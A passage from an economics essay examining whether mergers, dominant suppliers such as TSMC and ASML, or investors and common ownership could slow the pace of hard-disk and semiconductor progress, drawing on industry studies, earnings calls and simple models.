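In Igami and Uetake's model of the hard disk industry, allowing mergers all the way to a monopoly would have reduced innovation by about 7 percent compared with actual practice. This differs from Goettler and Gordon's result for Intel partly because the two models treat buyers differently. In Goettler and Gordon's model, a monopolist keeps innovating because it competes with its own past sales. Igami and Uetake left out this competition because, as their 2016 draft points out, new versions of Windows and new Intel processors led people to replace their computers, not better hard disks.

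An "innovation" here means that a firm improves its productivity relative to the industry's trend. Igami and Uetake treated Kryder's law as a trend that no firm's decisions could alter, so their 7 percent does not measure how much a monopoly would have slowed it.

Their model also provides little evidence about newcomers, because firms had almost stopped entering by 1996. Newcomers had mattered in earlier decades, when the leading makers of hard disks changed several times. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021), a survey of such models, describes earlier work by Igami on why newcomers were more likely to introduce new kinds of disk. The established firms' new products took sales from their old ones, which is Arrow's argument.

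*Mergers and innovation* (Bennato, Davies and colleagues, 2021) examines what happened after the last mergers between hard disk makers. In 2011 and 2012 Seagate bought Samsung's hard disk business, Western Digital bought Hitachi's, and Toshiba took over some of Hitachi's production lines. The researchers used flash memory makers as a comparison to estimate what the firms would have done without the mergers. At Seagate and Western Digital, research spending as a share of revenue rose about 2.5 percentage points more than expected, but all three firms received fewer patents. Seagate introduced about four more new models per quarter than expected, and Western Digital about five fewer. Prices were probably lower than expected, though the estimate for the three firms together was statistically significant only if the effects were assumed to begin immediately.

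This is some evidence that going from five firms to three did not reduce research, but the firms were not free to choose how much to spend. China's competition authority had approved the mergers on the condition that Seagate spend at least $800 million a year on research, which was less than it had spent before, and that Western Digital not reduce its research spending at all. It also made Western Digital run Hitachi's business separately for two years, while Seagate had to keep Samsung's separate for only one. Bennato and colleagues think these stricter terms may explain why Western Digital got less out of its research.

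### The floods of 2011

In October 2011, while these mergers were under way, floods in Thailand hit factories in an area that made about a quarter of the world's hard disks. In *Slowing Moore's Law*, the writer Gwern Branwen used the floods to test whether a trend of this kind recovers quickly from a shock. In March 2011 Branwen had bought a 1.5-terabyte disk for $51, or about 29 gigabytes per dollar. If the price per gigabyte halved every year, a 3-terabyte disk should have cost about the same a year later. The cheapest cost $200, and Branwen concluded that the floods had set the trend back two years.

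By August 2012 the price had fallen to $150, or 20 gigabytes per dollar. Branwen then made four forecasts of how much storage a dollar would buy if prices went back to halving every year, without making up for lost time. All four were too optimistic.

| Date | Forecast (gigabytes per dollar) | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| March 2013 | 26.6 | 22.3 |
| August 2013 | 40.0 | 23.3 |
| March 2014 | 53.6 | 30.0 |
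| August 2014 | 79.0 | 33.0 |

It took until March 2014 for a dollar to buy as much storage as it had in Branwen's purchase three years earlier. But much of the error came from assuming that prices would halve every year. The Register (2014) gives a slower version of Kryder's law, in which storage density more than doubles every two years. According to DSHR's Blog (2016), the cost of storing a byte on disk had fallen by 30 to 40 percent a year for three decades. At those rates, a dollar would have bought 41 to 56 gigabytes in August 2014. It actually bought 33, a much smaller shortfall than the one calculated from yearly halving.

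The backup company Backblaze buys disks in large numbers, and its own records show that the price it paid per gigabyte rose from 4 cents before the floods to as much as 6 cents, and did not return to 4 cents until September 2013. Its cost per gigabyte fell by about 26 percent a year from 2009 to 2011, but by only about 14 percent a year from 2015 to 2017. IBM's figures show less of a slowdown. *Moore's Law Scaling Realities for Storage Components*, by Fontana, Decad and Biskeborn, reports that the cost per gigabyte fell by an average of 21 percent a year from 2008 to 2016, and by 23 percent in 2016.

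The floods damaged factories, but manufacturers had restored their output by September 2012. Prices stayed high after that. A temporary loss of factories can explain why prices rose and took time to come down, but not why they were falling more slowly several years later.

Both the mergers and technical limits could explain that. Three firms have less reason than five to undercut each other, as Branwen noted. But the technology was already behind schedule before the floods and the last mergers. In 2008 Seagate expected to replace its recording method in 2009 with one that heats the disk as it writes, and to replace that one in 2013. Disks still used the old method in 2016, according to DSHR's Blog.

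These causes are hard to separate because they overlapped and affected each other. A manager from Hitachi's disk business told Igami and Uetake that firms had to combine their engineers because further improvement was becoming harder, so technical limits may have helped cause the mergers. The founder of another disk maker said most mergers were meant "to kill competitors". Earlier mergers had also concentrated production in fewer places, which made the floods more damaging.

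The timing also makes it hard to separate the effects of the mergers and the floods statistically. Igami and Uetake estimate that disk prices during the floods were 30 or 73 percent higher than expected from the cost of the platters, depending on whether they also took computer sales into account. These estimates include the effects of anything else that happened in the same months, including the mergers. And because the same few firms supplied the whole world, no region had hard disk makers that escaped both the mergers and the floods.

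### Merging, fixing prices and agreeing on a pace

None of these studies models an agreement between competing firms to slow down. Firms that merge, firms that fix prices and firms that agree on a pace have different reasons to innovate.

After a merger, one owner sets the research budget and keeps the profit, so no partner can cheat. The owner may slow down because a new product replaces its old one, or keep going because it needs its customers to upgrade. Goettler and Gordon simulated a market without AMD from the beginning, rather than a merger of Intel and AMD, which would have left one owner with two products and two research teams.

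Members of a price cartel still decide separately how much research to do. Goettler and Gordon compare their model with a 2005 model by Philippe Aghion and colleagues, in which firms with equally good technology can collude on price. Collusion makes being level more rewarding, so the leading firms do less research to get ahead of each other, while a firm that is behind does more to catch up. Collusion can therefore raise or lower the overall pace.

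Firms that agreed only on a pace could still compete on price, and each would have a reason to break the agreement. The closest evidence is another of Goettler and Gordon's simulations, which they mention only briefly. In it, no firm can innovate. Intel and AMD would together have earned about 15 percent more than with innovation, while a monopolist would have earned about 2.5 percent less. With both firms in the market, buyers would have lost about 40 percent of their consumer surplus.

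The two rivals' profits fit the prisoner's dilemma described earlier. A monopolist had no reason to stop innovating, because it kept enough of the gains to make the spending worthwhile. So even though a monopolist did not slow down, competing firms might still gain from a slowdown.

The simulation imposed a complete stop from outside, so it does not show what a slower schedule would have earned the firms or whether they would have kept to it. The combined profit also leaves out how they would have shared the gain. Intel had the better processor for most of the 1990s, so a freeze then would have kept AMD in second place. AMD might have refused to take part even though the two firms together would have made more money.

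## Does any single firm control the pace?

If one firm controlled the pace of Moore's law, new nodes would come late for the whole industry whenever that firm was late. For most of the industry's history this did not happen. According to Flamm, Intel sold the first DRAM chips in 1970, but Japanese firms took over that market in the early 1980s. The memory makers then kept introducing new nodes while Intel lagged behind. Intel caught up in 1997 and stayed at the front for about twenty years, until it had problems with its 10-nanometre node and TSMC overtook it.

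In all these cases, another firm was close enough to take over. In 2026 TSMC has only two rivals at the leading edge. ASML supplies all three firms with lithography machines and has no rival for its most advanced models.

### Intel's 10-nanometre delay

Intel introduced its 14-nanometre node in 2014 and planned to ship 10-nanometre processors in 2016. *Intel Delays Mass Production of 10 nm CPUs to 2019* (Shilov, 2018) traces how that date moved.

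| When Intel gave the date | Expected start of volume production |
|---|---|
| Original plan | Second half of 2016 |
| July 2015 | Second half of 2017 |
| By early 2018 | Second half of 2018 |
| April 2018 | 2019 |

In July 2018 Intel promised to have 10-nanometre products in shops for the 2019 holiday season, about three years later than planned, as TOP500's *Intel on Defensive Again Regarding Chip Manufacturing Plans* reported. It kept that promise, and in the meantime it sold several generations of processors made with improved versions of its 14-nanometre process.

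The main cause was the number of defective chips. Intel had tried to fit 2.7 times as many transistors into the same area, whereas a traditional node doubled the number. Its chief executive, Brian Krzanich, admitted that the company "bit off a little too much", according to Warp2Search's *Intel outlines its struggles with 10-nm chip production*. The process used light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres, which is too long to print such fine patterns in one exposure, so engineers had to split the pattern for some features into as many as six. EUV light, at 13.5 nanometres, would have avoided most of this splitting, but Intel did not think EUV machines would be ready for production in 2019.

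Extra exposures take time and give each chip more chances to fail. Suppose every exposure ruins 1 percent of the chips, and a process has ten layers with very fine patterns. With one exposure per layer, about 10 percent of the chips are lost. With six per layer, the loss is 45 percent:

**1 − 0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 0.45**

TSMC also made its first 7-nanometre chips without EUV, so a node of this kind was possible with the older light. Intel had combined the older light with a very ambitious density target and, probably, new materials for the contacts and wiring. TOP500's *In Intel's Arduous Journey to 10 nm, Moore's Law Comes Up Short* suggests that complacency also played a part. Intel's 14-nanometre processors had no direct competition, so it had little reason to sell 10-nanometre chips before they were cheaper to make. That may explain why Intel could wait, but it doesn't look like a decision to slow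 down, because a firm that wanted a longer cycle would have been unlikely to keep announcing dates and then missing them.

While Intel struggled, TSMC began volume production at 7 nanometres in 2018. Analysts thought this process could compete closely with Intel's 10-nanometre one, according to Electronic Design's *Intel Resets Clock 10 Nanometer Manufacturing Process*, so the two can count as the same step despite their names. The industry therefore took this step two years later than Intel had planned to, and Intel itself was three years late.

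Intel's plan was faster than the usual trend, however. If density doubles every two years, a 2.7-fold increase takes

**2 × log₂(2.7) ≈ 2.9 years**

The industry took about four years to move on from Intel's 14-nanometre node, and Intel took five. Against the trend, the leading edge was about one year late and Intel about two. TSMC might have moved faster if Intel had been on time, but there is no way to check.

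TSMC says it began 5-nanometre production in 2020, 3-nanometre production in 2022 and 2-nanometre production at the end of 2025. That is about one new node every two and a half years, close to the rate of the DRAM makers around 1990. The loss of the industry's longest-serving leader barely changed how often it introduced nodes, although each node now adds much less density than it did then.

### From about twenty chip makers to three

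About 20 companies made logic chips at the 130-nanometre node in the early 2000s. Texas Instruments, Fujitsu, IBM and others later stopped developing nodes of their own, and GlobalFoundries gave up its 7-nanometre process in 2018. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) identifies Samsung and Intel as TSMC's only remaining competitors at the leading edge. Even Intel has TSMC make some of its processors.

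A chip maker can start a node only when the last of the technologies it needs is ready, but the industry needs only one chip maker to get there:

**date of a new node = the earliest date on which any chip maker has everything it needs**

A late chip maker delays a new node only if no other firm is ready sooner. Suppose each firm has a 30 percent chance of being at least a year late, and the delays are independent. With 20 firms, the chance that all of them are late is practically zero. With three it is 2.7 percent, and with one it is 30 percent. The real figure for 2026 is probably between 2.7 and 30 percent, since Samsung and Intel are behind TSMC. A delay at a supplier that all three firms share is worse because it holds them all up at once.

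The table sets out who could replace the leading firm at four stages of production.

| Stage | Leader | Possible replacements | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | ASML | None at present | Probably more than ten years |
| Leading-edge foundries | TSMC | Samsung, Intel | Three to five years for a customer to move |
| Memory for AI chips | SK Hynix, Samsung | Micron | Already selling it, but a new factory takes two to three years |
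| Design of AI chips | Nvidia | AMD, Google, Amazon | Already have their own chips |

A chip designer has little control over when a new node arrives. Nvidia is moving to TSMC's 3-nanometre node with its Rubin processors in 2026, about four years after TSMC began production on that node. Makers of phones and personal computers bought most of the early output. AMD, Google and Amazon are also on 3 nanometres or moving to it, and AMD will make part of its next AI processor on N2, TSMC's next node. If Nvidia stayed on an old node, these firms would gain an advantage over it, and TSMC would still have customers for the new one.

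The three makers of high-bandwidth memory are also close enough to replace each other's technology. Nvidia wants HBM4, the next generation, to send about 11 gigabits a second through each connection. Chiam and colleagues reported that SK Hynix and Samsung were closer to this speed than Micron in March 2026. If one of the two leaders slowed its research, the other would win its customers' orders. Replacing the slower firm's output would be harder, because all three firms are short of factory space and high-bandwidth memory uses about three times as much wafer capacity per bit as ordinary DRAM.

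### Could ASML slow everyone down?

ASML is the only company that makes EUV machines. It delivered its first experimental ones in 2006, and chip makers began to use EUV in volume only around 2019. A newcomer could learn from ASML's work but would still have to build the light source, mirrors and supply chain. Other firms are trying different methods: Canon has sold machines since 2023 that press a pattern into the coating like a stamp, and Substrate, an American start-up, announced an X-ray machine in 2025. Neither was a substitute for EUV in making advanced processors.

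If equipment suppliers set the long-run pace, as in Pillai's model, ASML has more influence than any chip maker, because slower improvement in its machines would affect TSMC, Samsung, Intel and the memory makers.

But a late machine does not necessarily delay a node. TSMC reached 7 nanometres without EUV by exposing the same layer several times. It is now doing without ASML's newest type of machine, High-NA EUV, whose larger optics print finer lines. ASML shipped the first one to Intel at the end of 2023, but TSMC plans to adopt them only in 2030, two years after A14 is due. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, expects the technology to be mature by then and cheap enough for volume production, according to 张. If ASML had released High-NA three years later, TSMC could have kept the same schedule up to A14.

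These workarounds have limits, as Intel found with its six exposures. A pause at ASML would first make new nodes more expensive, then delay them if it continued. It would probably have to last longer than one node cycle to slow the leading edge much.

ASML competes with the machines it has already sold, as Intel does in Goettler and Gordon's simulation without AMD, so it has a reason to keep improving them. That reason is weaker when customers are expanding, because they need more machines anyway. If ASML held back a better model, it would give up the higher price it could charge and give its customers a reason to fund an alternative, as Intel, TSMC and Samsung once funded ASML's research. But a replacement is perhaps ten years away, so ASML would not lose many sales for a long time.

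ASML could also restrict capacity by building fewer machines of the existing type. That would limit how many advanced chips the world could make, but it would not postpone any node. In July 2026, an analyst on TSMC's earnings call (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026) mentioned that ASML had just announced the opposite, an expansion of its EUV capacity for 2028.

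### Could TSMC delay the next node?

Customers cannot leave TSMC quickly. In January 2026, its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said on the *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that designers need two or three years to make full use of a new process and another one or two to reach volume production. In July he put the total at about five years.

TSMC has already struggled with one node since taking the lead. The first version of its 3-nanometre process had too many defects and cost too much for the density it added. Customers adopted the node more widely only when TSMC offered a cheaper version that used EUV for fewer layers. Neither Samsung nor Intel overtook TSMC during this period, whereas TSMC had overtaken Intel at 7 nanometres.

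If TSMC announced at the end of 2026 that it was postponing A14 from 2028 to 2030, a customer that turned to Samsung immediately would have chips in volume between the end of 2029 and the end of 2031. The leading edge would slip by one year if Samsung's own 1.4-nanometre node arrived in 2029 as planned and was as good as A14, and by two years otherwise. Most customers would still be waiting for Samsung's chips when A14 arrived, so TSMC might lose few of them to a single delay.

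A permanently longer cycle would be riskier for TSMC, because customers could plan around it. If a customer spent several years moving its designs to Samsung or Intel, TSMC would need just as long to win it back. So TSMC could probably slow the leading edge by itself for one node, but slowing it for many nodes would require Samsung and Intel to slow down too.

The saving from slower research would be small compared with this risk. TSMC spent $30 billion on research and development in the five years to 2025, an average of $6 billion a year. Its revenue in 2025 was $122 billion, with a gross margin of about 60 percent. Losing a tenth of those sales would cost

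**0.1 × $122 billion × 0.6 ≈ $7 billion**

a year in gross profit, more than it would save by stopping research altogether.

TSMC could save money by using its existing machines for longer. It says the equipment for a given monthly output costs substantially more for its 2-nanometre node, N2, than for its 3-nanometre node, and will cost more again for a later node, A14. New nodes also lower its profit margin at first. Growing N2 production was expected to reduce its gross margin by 3 to 4 percentage points in the second half of 2026. TSMC therefore has financial reasons to want more time between nodes, and its main reason not to is the fear of losing its lead. So far it has kept to its dates. In July TSMC said that developing a node like A14, building the factories and reaching full output now takes five to seven years, and that A14 was on track.

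### Is TSMC already holding back AI?

TSMC could also restrain the industry by building too few factories, and some analysts think it already has. In January 2026 Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* called the company a brake on AI. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the largest cloud companies raised their investment sharply. But TSMC's capital spending, most of which goes on factories and machines, fell in both 2023 and 2024. A factory takes two to three years to build, so the industry now lacks the ones TSMC did not start in those years.

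Executives at Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta had said they could not meet demand for AI computing. When Wei asked cloud companies whether electricity would run short, they told him that "silicon from TSMC is a bottleneck". Buyers who want more chips have a reason to say this, and Wei doesn't take their forecasts at face value. He told analysts in July that every customer tells him the truth, but that all the truths put together are not the truth. TSMC sends staff to check that customers are building the data centres they describe.

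Stratechery accepts that TSMC's caution is rational. Most of a foundry's costs are for factories and machines, which it has to pay for even if orders dry up. If TSMC builds too little, however, the cloud companies lose much of the profit. An invented example shows why the two sides want different amounts of capacity. Suppose an extra factory would earn TSMC $6 billion if demand holds up and lose it $4 billion if demand falls. If *p* is the probability that demand holds up, TSMC gains from building it when

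**6*p* > 4(1 − *p*), or *p* > 0.4**

If the factory's chips would also earn cloud companies $20 billion, the factory is worth building for TSMC and its customers together when

**26*p* > 4(1 − *p*), or *p* > 0.13**

When *p* is between 0.13 and 0.4, TSMC turns down a factory that would be worth having overall. Stratechery argues that only competition would change this, because TSMC would then risk losing business by not building. But customers could cover part of the loss. If they covered half, TSMC would build whenever *p* was above 0.25.

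In *The Reordering To AI/HPC*, the consultancy Creative Strategies considers TSMC's approach reasonable. It estimates that TSMC's output falls 20 to 25 percent short of demand, which three or four new factories might fix, and that factories lose money when less than 75 to 80 percent of their capacity is in use. Together, these estimates weaken the case for caution. If TSMC built enough to meet all of today's demand, and demand later fell to what it can supply now, 75 to 80 percent of its capacity would still be in use and it would roughly break even. It would lose money only if demand fell further. However, Creative Strategies admits that the shortfall is hard to estimate, and chip markets have had deep falls before.

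TSMC has become more aggressive about expanding since January. It then planned capital spending of $52 to $56 billion for 2026, up from $40.9 billion in 2025, and in July it raised the plan to $60 to $64 billion. TechNode's *TSMC accelerates 2nm expansion as AI demand surges* (2026) reports that TSMC said in April it was doubling the speed at which it adds advanced capacity, with five 2-nanometre factories starting up during the year. TSMC usually stops expanding a node once it reaches its planned capacity, but it is now building more 3-nanometre factories.

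But TSMC's sales have grown about as fast as its capital spending, which was 33 percent of revenue in 2024 and 34 percent in 2025 and is planned at about 35 percent of expected revenue in 2026. In October, TSMC raised its 2026 sales growth forecast to 44 percent and left its spending plan unchanged (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged*, 2026). These figures suggest that TSMC is following demand rather than building far ahead of it. Wei said that month that the gap between supply and demand was still large and that he could not tell whether it would grow or shrink, according to 郑.

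Fear of being left with empty factories explains TSMC's behaviour better than a plan to push up prices by holding back output. A firm with such a plan would probably charge more than TSMC does. TSMC's gross margin rose from 62 percent at the end of 2025 to 68 percent in the second quarter of 2026, but Wei joked that he was jealous of a memory company's 86 percent. He also said that customers could not survive if TSMC suddenly multiplied its prices by four or five.

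The shortage of 3-nanometre capacity limits how many AI chips the world can make. Chiam and colleagues calculated that moving a quarter of the 3-nanometre wafers meant for smartphones in 2026 to AI would yield about 700,000 more Rubin processors. Those processors would also need high-bandwidth memory, which is scarce too, so TSMC's capacity is not the only constraint. But the shortage has not delayed new nodes. N2 entered production on schedule, and the shortage is pushing some phone makers to adopt it sooner.

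### New entrants

High prices and long queues should attract new chip makers. The most prominent candidate is Terafab, a chip-making project that Elon Musk's companies Tesla and SpaceX launched. Wei replied, as quoted by SemiWiki, that a new factory takes two to three years to build, with "no shortcuts", and more time to reach full output. Terafab would also need to develop its own manufacturing process or get one from an existing chip maker. Rapidus, a Japanese company founded in 2022, did the latter, starting from IBM's research, and planned to make 2-nanometre chips in volume in 2027.

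By October 2026 TSMC was in talks with Terafab about using the project's capacity. Wei said that several arrangements were possible but that TSMC would have to run the factory. According to *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026), supply-chain sources saw the October earnings call as a sign that TSMC was using its bargaining power more openly. If TSMC gets its terms, Terafab will add capacity but will not be a rival that could bring out the next node if TSMC were late.

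## Can investors change the pace?

A chip maker has to find billions of dollars for every new node, years before the node earns anything. Investors could in principle slow the pace by refusing to supply that money. In 2012, three chip makers instead paid ASML to develop its next machines sooner. Since then, the owner of one chip maker has stopped funding the firm's next node, and Intel has warned that it might give up its own.

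### What a fab costs

In the mid-1990s Gordon Moore began talking publicly about a second trend, which he credited to Arthur Rock, an early investor in Intel. Rock had noticed that the cost of chip-making tools doubled every four years. People now usually apply Rock's law, also called Moore's second law, to the cost of a whole fab. The table uses estimates collected in *Slowing Moore's Law*, not adjusted for inflation. The last column shows what Rock's law predicts from the 1998 figure.

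| Year | Estimated cost of an advanced fab | Rock's law, starting from 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | $1.5 billion | $1.5 billion |
| 2003 | $2 billion | $3.6 billion |
| 2007 | $3 billion | $7 billion |
| 2010 | $5 billion | $12 billion |
| 2017 | $10–12 billion | $40 billion |
| 2028 (planned) | over $32 billion | $270 billion |

The main exception to Rock's law came around 2000. The law implied that a fab would cost $5 billion by the late 1990s and $10 billion by 2003, but the research firm VLSI Research put the cost at about $2 billion in both periods. Fabs were also processing at least twice as many wafers per hour as in the early 1990s. Costs then began to climb again, doubling about every six years from 2003 to 2017 according to the table, although one estimate of $20 billion for a TSMC fab in 2017 would fit Rock's four-year doubling. The estimates cover fabs of different sizes, so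 the rate is approximate.

A more expensive fab doesn't necessarily make more expensive chips. If it costs twice as much and processes twice as many wafers, the cost per wafer stays the same. But its owner has to raise twice as much money upfront and find buyers for twice as many wafers. The economics blog Conversable Economist (2025) reports that TSMC typically spends 30 to 50 percent of its revenue on factories and equipment, and often more than 40 to 60 percent once research is included.

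This limits how many firms can stay at the leading edge. Suppose the revenue a firm needs doubles every six years along with the cost of a fab, while the industry's total revenue doubles every twelve. The number of firms the industry can support then halves every twelve years, so 20 firms become 5 after 24 years. The actual number fell from about 20 to three in roughly that time.

### Paying ASML to go faster

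In July 2012 ASML offered its largest customers up to a quarter of its shares and asked them to help pay for its research (ASML, 2012). It wanted to speed up development of the next generation of EUV machines and of machines for 450-millimetre wafers, both of which it expected in the second half of the decade. Intel joined first, TSMC followed in August, and Samsung completed the programme.

| Investor | Stake in ASML | Paid for shares | Research funding over five years |
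|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | 15% | €2.5 billion | €829 million |
| TSMC | 5% | €838 million | €276 million |
| Samsung | 3% | €503 million | about €275 million |
| Total | 23% | €3.85 billion | €1.38 billion |

(Samsung's research funding is what remained of ASML's target after the other two had paid.)

ASML passed the money for the shares on to its other shareholders. Only the €1.38 billion, about a quarter of the total, was meant for research. That came to €276 million a year.

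Intel (2012) hoped to get the new machines up to two years sooner. It assigned two-thirds of its research money to the larger wafers. Brian Krzanich, its chief operating officer, expected them to cut the cost of a chip by 30 to 40 percent. TSMC (2012) named the rising cost of making wafers as one of the biggest challenges in shrinking chips further.

The research would also help competitors, because ASML promised to make the results available to every chip maker without restrictions. A firm normally gets only part of the benefit when it pays for research that its rivals can use. Owning shares in ASML would return some of the rest to Intel, which would receive 15 percent of ASML's profit on machines sold to TSMC and Samsung.

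The results were mixed. Intel had set aside most of its research money for 450-millimetre machines, but ASML paused that work at the end of 2013, the first of the five years of planned funding. Chip makers began to use EUV in volume around 2019, within the period ASML had given, but nobody can say how much later it would have come without the extra money. Intel had promised 60 percent of the research funding but designed its troubled 10-nanometre process without EUV.

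The three investors could not have used their shares to slow ASML down, because Dutch foundations held the shares and they carried no votes except in a few extraordinary circumstances. The investors could still have withheld research money or orders for machines, but doing so did not require owning shares.

### An owner that stopped paying

GlobalFoundries began in 2008, when AMD spun off its factories. Its owner, Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi government investment company, spent well over $20 billion on it in ten years (Shilov and Cutress, 2018, *GlobalFoundries Stops All 7nm Development*). In August 2018, GlobalFoundries put its 7-nanometre process on hold indefinitely and stopped its research on the 5- and 3-nanometre nodes.

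The process itself seems to have worked. GlobalFoundries' chief technology officer, Gary Patton, told Shilov and Cutress that the reasons were financial, and the company was only a few months from sending customers' first designs to the factory. But *GLOBALFOUNDRIES Pivot Explained* (Jones, 2018) reports that the company's operating loss grew from 8 percent of revenue in 2016 to 27 percent in 2017. On sales of about $6.2 billion, the 2017 loss was about $1.7 billion.

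The company was also too small to make 7 nanometres profitable. It was reportedly installing equipment for 15,000 wafers a month, while the average foundry fab for 300-millimetre wafers could process 34,000. If a node costs $2 billion to develop and stays in production for four years, development adds about $2,800 to the cost of each wafer at 15,000 wafers a month, but only about $700 at 60,000. Larger fabs also use their machines more efficiently, which matters because equipment and buildings make up about 60 percent of the cost of a leading-edge wafer.

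Making even 12,000 wafers a month required another $3 billion, and GlobalFoundries could pay only half of that from its own cash. Another fab and a further node or two would have cost Mubadala $10 to $15 billion. Stopping after 7 nanometres was not a good option either, because customers who design for one node expect their supplier to offer the next. Mubadala therefore faced payments with no obvious end, while its chief executive wanted its investments to start producing cash.

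When GlobalFoundries' new chief executive, Tom Caulfield, visited its customers, he found that many had never planned to use 7 nanometres, and that those who did needed more chips than the company could make. Others worried that spending on 7 nanometres would take money away from the older processes they relied on. Patton told the journalist Samuel Moore, in *GlobalFoundries CTO on Why the Company Abandoned the “Bleeding Edge”*, that each new node had fewer customers while research costs kept rising.

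The decision appears to have helped the company's owner. GlobalFoundries cut 5 percent of its staff and moved money into chips for radio, cars and other uses that do not need the smallest transistors. Its public share offering in October 2021 was the largest by a chip company at the time, according to Columbia Engineering's *Thomas Caulfield*.

The leading edge did not slow down after GlobalFoundries stopped developing new nodes. The company had never been first to a new node, and AMD, its largest customer, had already designed its first 7-nanometre product for TSMC, which began volume production that year. Intel, Samsung and TSMC were still developing new nodes, so the exit mattered mainly because it removed a firm that might have stepped in if the others had failed.

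### Intel's condition for its next node

Seven years later Intel considered a similar exit. In July 2025 it told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that it had been "unsuccessful to date in securing any significant external foundry customers", according to CRN's *Intel's Earnings Bombshell*. Intel said it might pause or abandon 14A, the node after its current 18A, and later nodes if it could not find a significant external customer for 14A.

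Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, explained the reasoning in remarks quoted in Futurum Group's *Intel Q2 FY 2025 Results Beat on Revenue* (2025). Up to 18A, he said, Intel could earn a reasonable return by making only its own processors. The equipment for 14A would cost so much more that Intel also needed to sell capacity to others, and he would invest only when he was confident of a return. GlobalFoundries, a much smaller company, had already failed to overcome the same problem.

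In August 2025 the US government agreed to buy 433.3 million Intel shares, about 10 percent of the company, at $20.47 each, for $8.9 billion. Little of this was new support, because the government was in effect asking for shares in return for money it had already promised. According to Intel (2025), $5.7 billion came from grants the government had awarded but not yet paid, and the rest came from a programme to make secure chips for the government. Intel had received another $2.2 billion earlier, for a total of $11.1 billion.

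Accounts differ on whether the government's shares carry votes. Price and Liedtke (2025) call them non-voting, while Chowdhry (2025), in *Intel*, reports that the government will vote with Intel's board. Either way, the government has no board seat, so the shares give it little direct say over when Intel introduces a node.

Intel's position improved over the following year. In July 2026 it committed to mass production of 14A in 2028, the year TSMC plans to start making A14 (Shilov, 2026, *Intel commits to 14A mass production in 2028*). Intel (2026) announced that quarterly revenue had risen 25 percent from a year earlier, and that it was increasing its investment in equipment and factory space to meet demand from AI. The increase does not yet appear in its accounts, which show that it spent $7.6 billion on property, plant and equipment in the first half of 2026, down from $10.7 billion in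 the first half of 2025.

By September, Amazon, Apple, Nvidia and five other large companies were evaluating 14A, according to TechSpot's *Amazon, Apple, AMD, Google, Tesla, Microsoft, Nvidia, and Qualcomm* (2026). In November, Tan announced Intel's first outside customer for 18A but did not name it. The customer will use an improved version called 18A-P, according to Rojas's *Intel signs first outside customer for its 18A chip process* (2026). The deal makes Intel's foundry more credible, but it does not meet the 2025 condition, which was a customer for 14A.

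Intel's foundry still lost $1.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, although the company had cut the cost of making 18A chips by 40 percent (Hsiao, 2026, *Intel slashes 18A costs by 40% as foundry posts US$1.9 billion loss*). Intel's shares fell by as much as 30 percent the day after it published its results (Europa Press, 2026, *Intel se desploma hasta un 30% tras perder 11.441 millones de dólares*). The company had forecast earnings of 25 cents a share for the next quarter, 19 cents less than analysts expected (Martin, 2026, *Intel Hits 15-Year Data Center Growth Record*). Investors were reacting to the whole company's prospects, so the fall does not show that they wanted Intel to drop 14A. But a lower share price makes it more expensive for Intel to raise money by selling shares.

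If Intel had abandoned 14A, TSMC's schedule would probably have stayed the same, at least at first, but the industry would have had less insurance against delays. If each firm has a 30 percent chance of being late, as in the earlier example, the chance that all of them are late rises from 2.7 percent with three firms to 9 percent with two.

### When rivals have the same owners

Investors in one firm usually want it to beat its rivals, but an index fund that owns shares in all of them has less reason to care which one wins. Economists call this overlap in shareholding common ownership, and it could weaken competition even if the firms never make an agreement.

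A simple way to model this is to assume that each firm's managers maximise

**own profit + λ × rival's profit**

where λ is the weight they give to the rival because of what their shareholders own. If λ is 0, the firms compete as usual. If λ is 1, they behave as if they had merged.

In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, each firm earned 6 if both went slow and 4 if both went fast, while a firm that went fast alone earned 8 and left its rival with 2. Suppose the rival goes slow. Going slow is now worth 6 + 6λ to a firm, and going fast is worth 8 + 2λ. If the rival goes fast, the two choices are worth 2 + 8λ and 4 + 4λ. In both cases, going slow is better when

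**λ > 0.5**

Above that level, both firms go slow without a promise or a threat of punishment, because their owners would lose more from the rival's lower profit than they would gain from winning.

Common owners can also have reason to want more research. Suppose a project costs $1 billion and earns the firm $0.9 billion. A firm acting alone would reject it. But if the results also raise a rival's profit by $0.3 billion, and managers weight that profit at λ = 0.5, the project is worth $1.05 billion to them and goes ahead. Now suppose another $1 billion project earns the firm $1.2 billion, of which $0.6 billion comes out of the rival's profit. A firm acting alone would accept it, but at the same λ it is worth only $0.9 billion to the managers, so they drop it.

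Research on chip-making machines is closer to the first kind of project, because ASML sells its machines to every chip maker, while a race to the next node is closer to the second. The same fund could therefore want ASML to do more research and TSMC, Samsung and Intel to compete less fiercely to use the results first.

The best-known evidence on common ownership concerns prices. In *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership*, José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu (2018) found that US air fares rose on routes where the competing airlines came to share more of their owners. In *Common Ownership Does Not Have Anticompetitive Effects in the Airline Industry*, Patrick Dennis, Kristopher Gerardi and Carola Schenone (2022) re-examined the data. They traced the result to the airlines' market shares, which are part of the usual measure of common ownership, and not to who owned the airlines.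 Market shares and fares can move together for many reasons, so a link between them does not show that shareholders caused the higher fares.

Critics also question how a fund would influence prices. Fund managers rarely discuss individual products with a company, and many of its other shareholders own only one of the competitors. Those who believe in the effect reply that a fund could influence prices without giving instructions, either by not pressing executives to compete hard or by approving pay that does not reward them for taking business from rivals.

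In *Innovation: The Bright Side of Common Ownership?*, Miguel Antón, Florian Ederer, Mireia Giné and Martin Schmalz found that common ownership was associated with more innovation among firms that used similar technology and less among firms that sold similar products. This is close to the pattern in the two invented projects. TSMC, Samsung and Intel use similar technology and also sell similar products, so we can't tell from this finding which effect would be larger for them. None of these three studies measures how quickly chip makers introduce new nodes.

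### Would shareholders want a slower pace?

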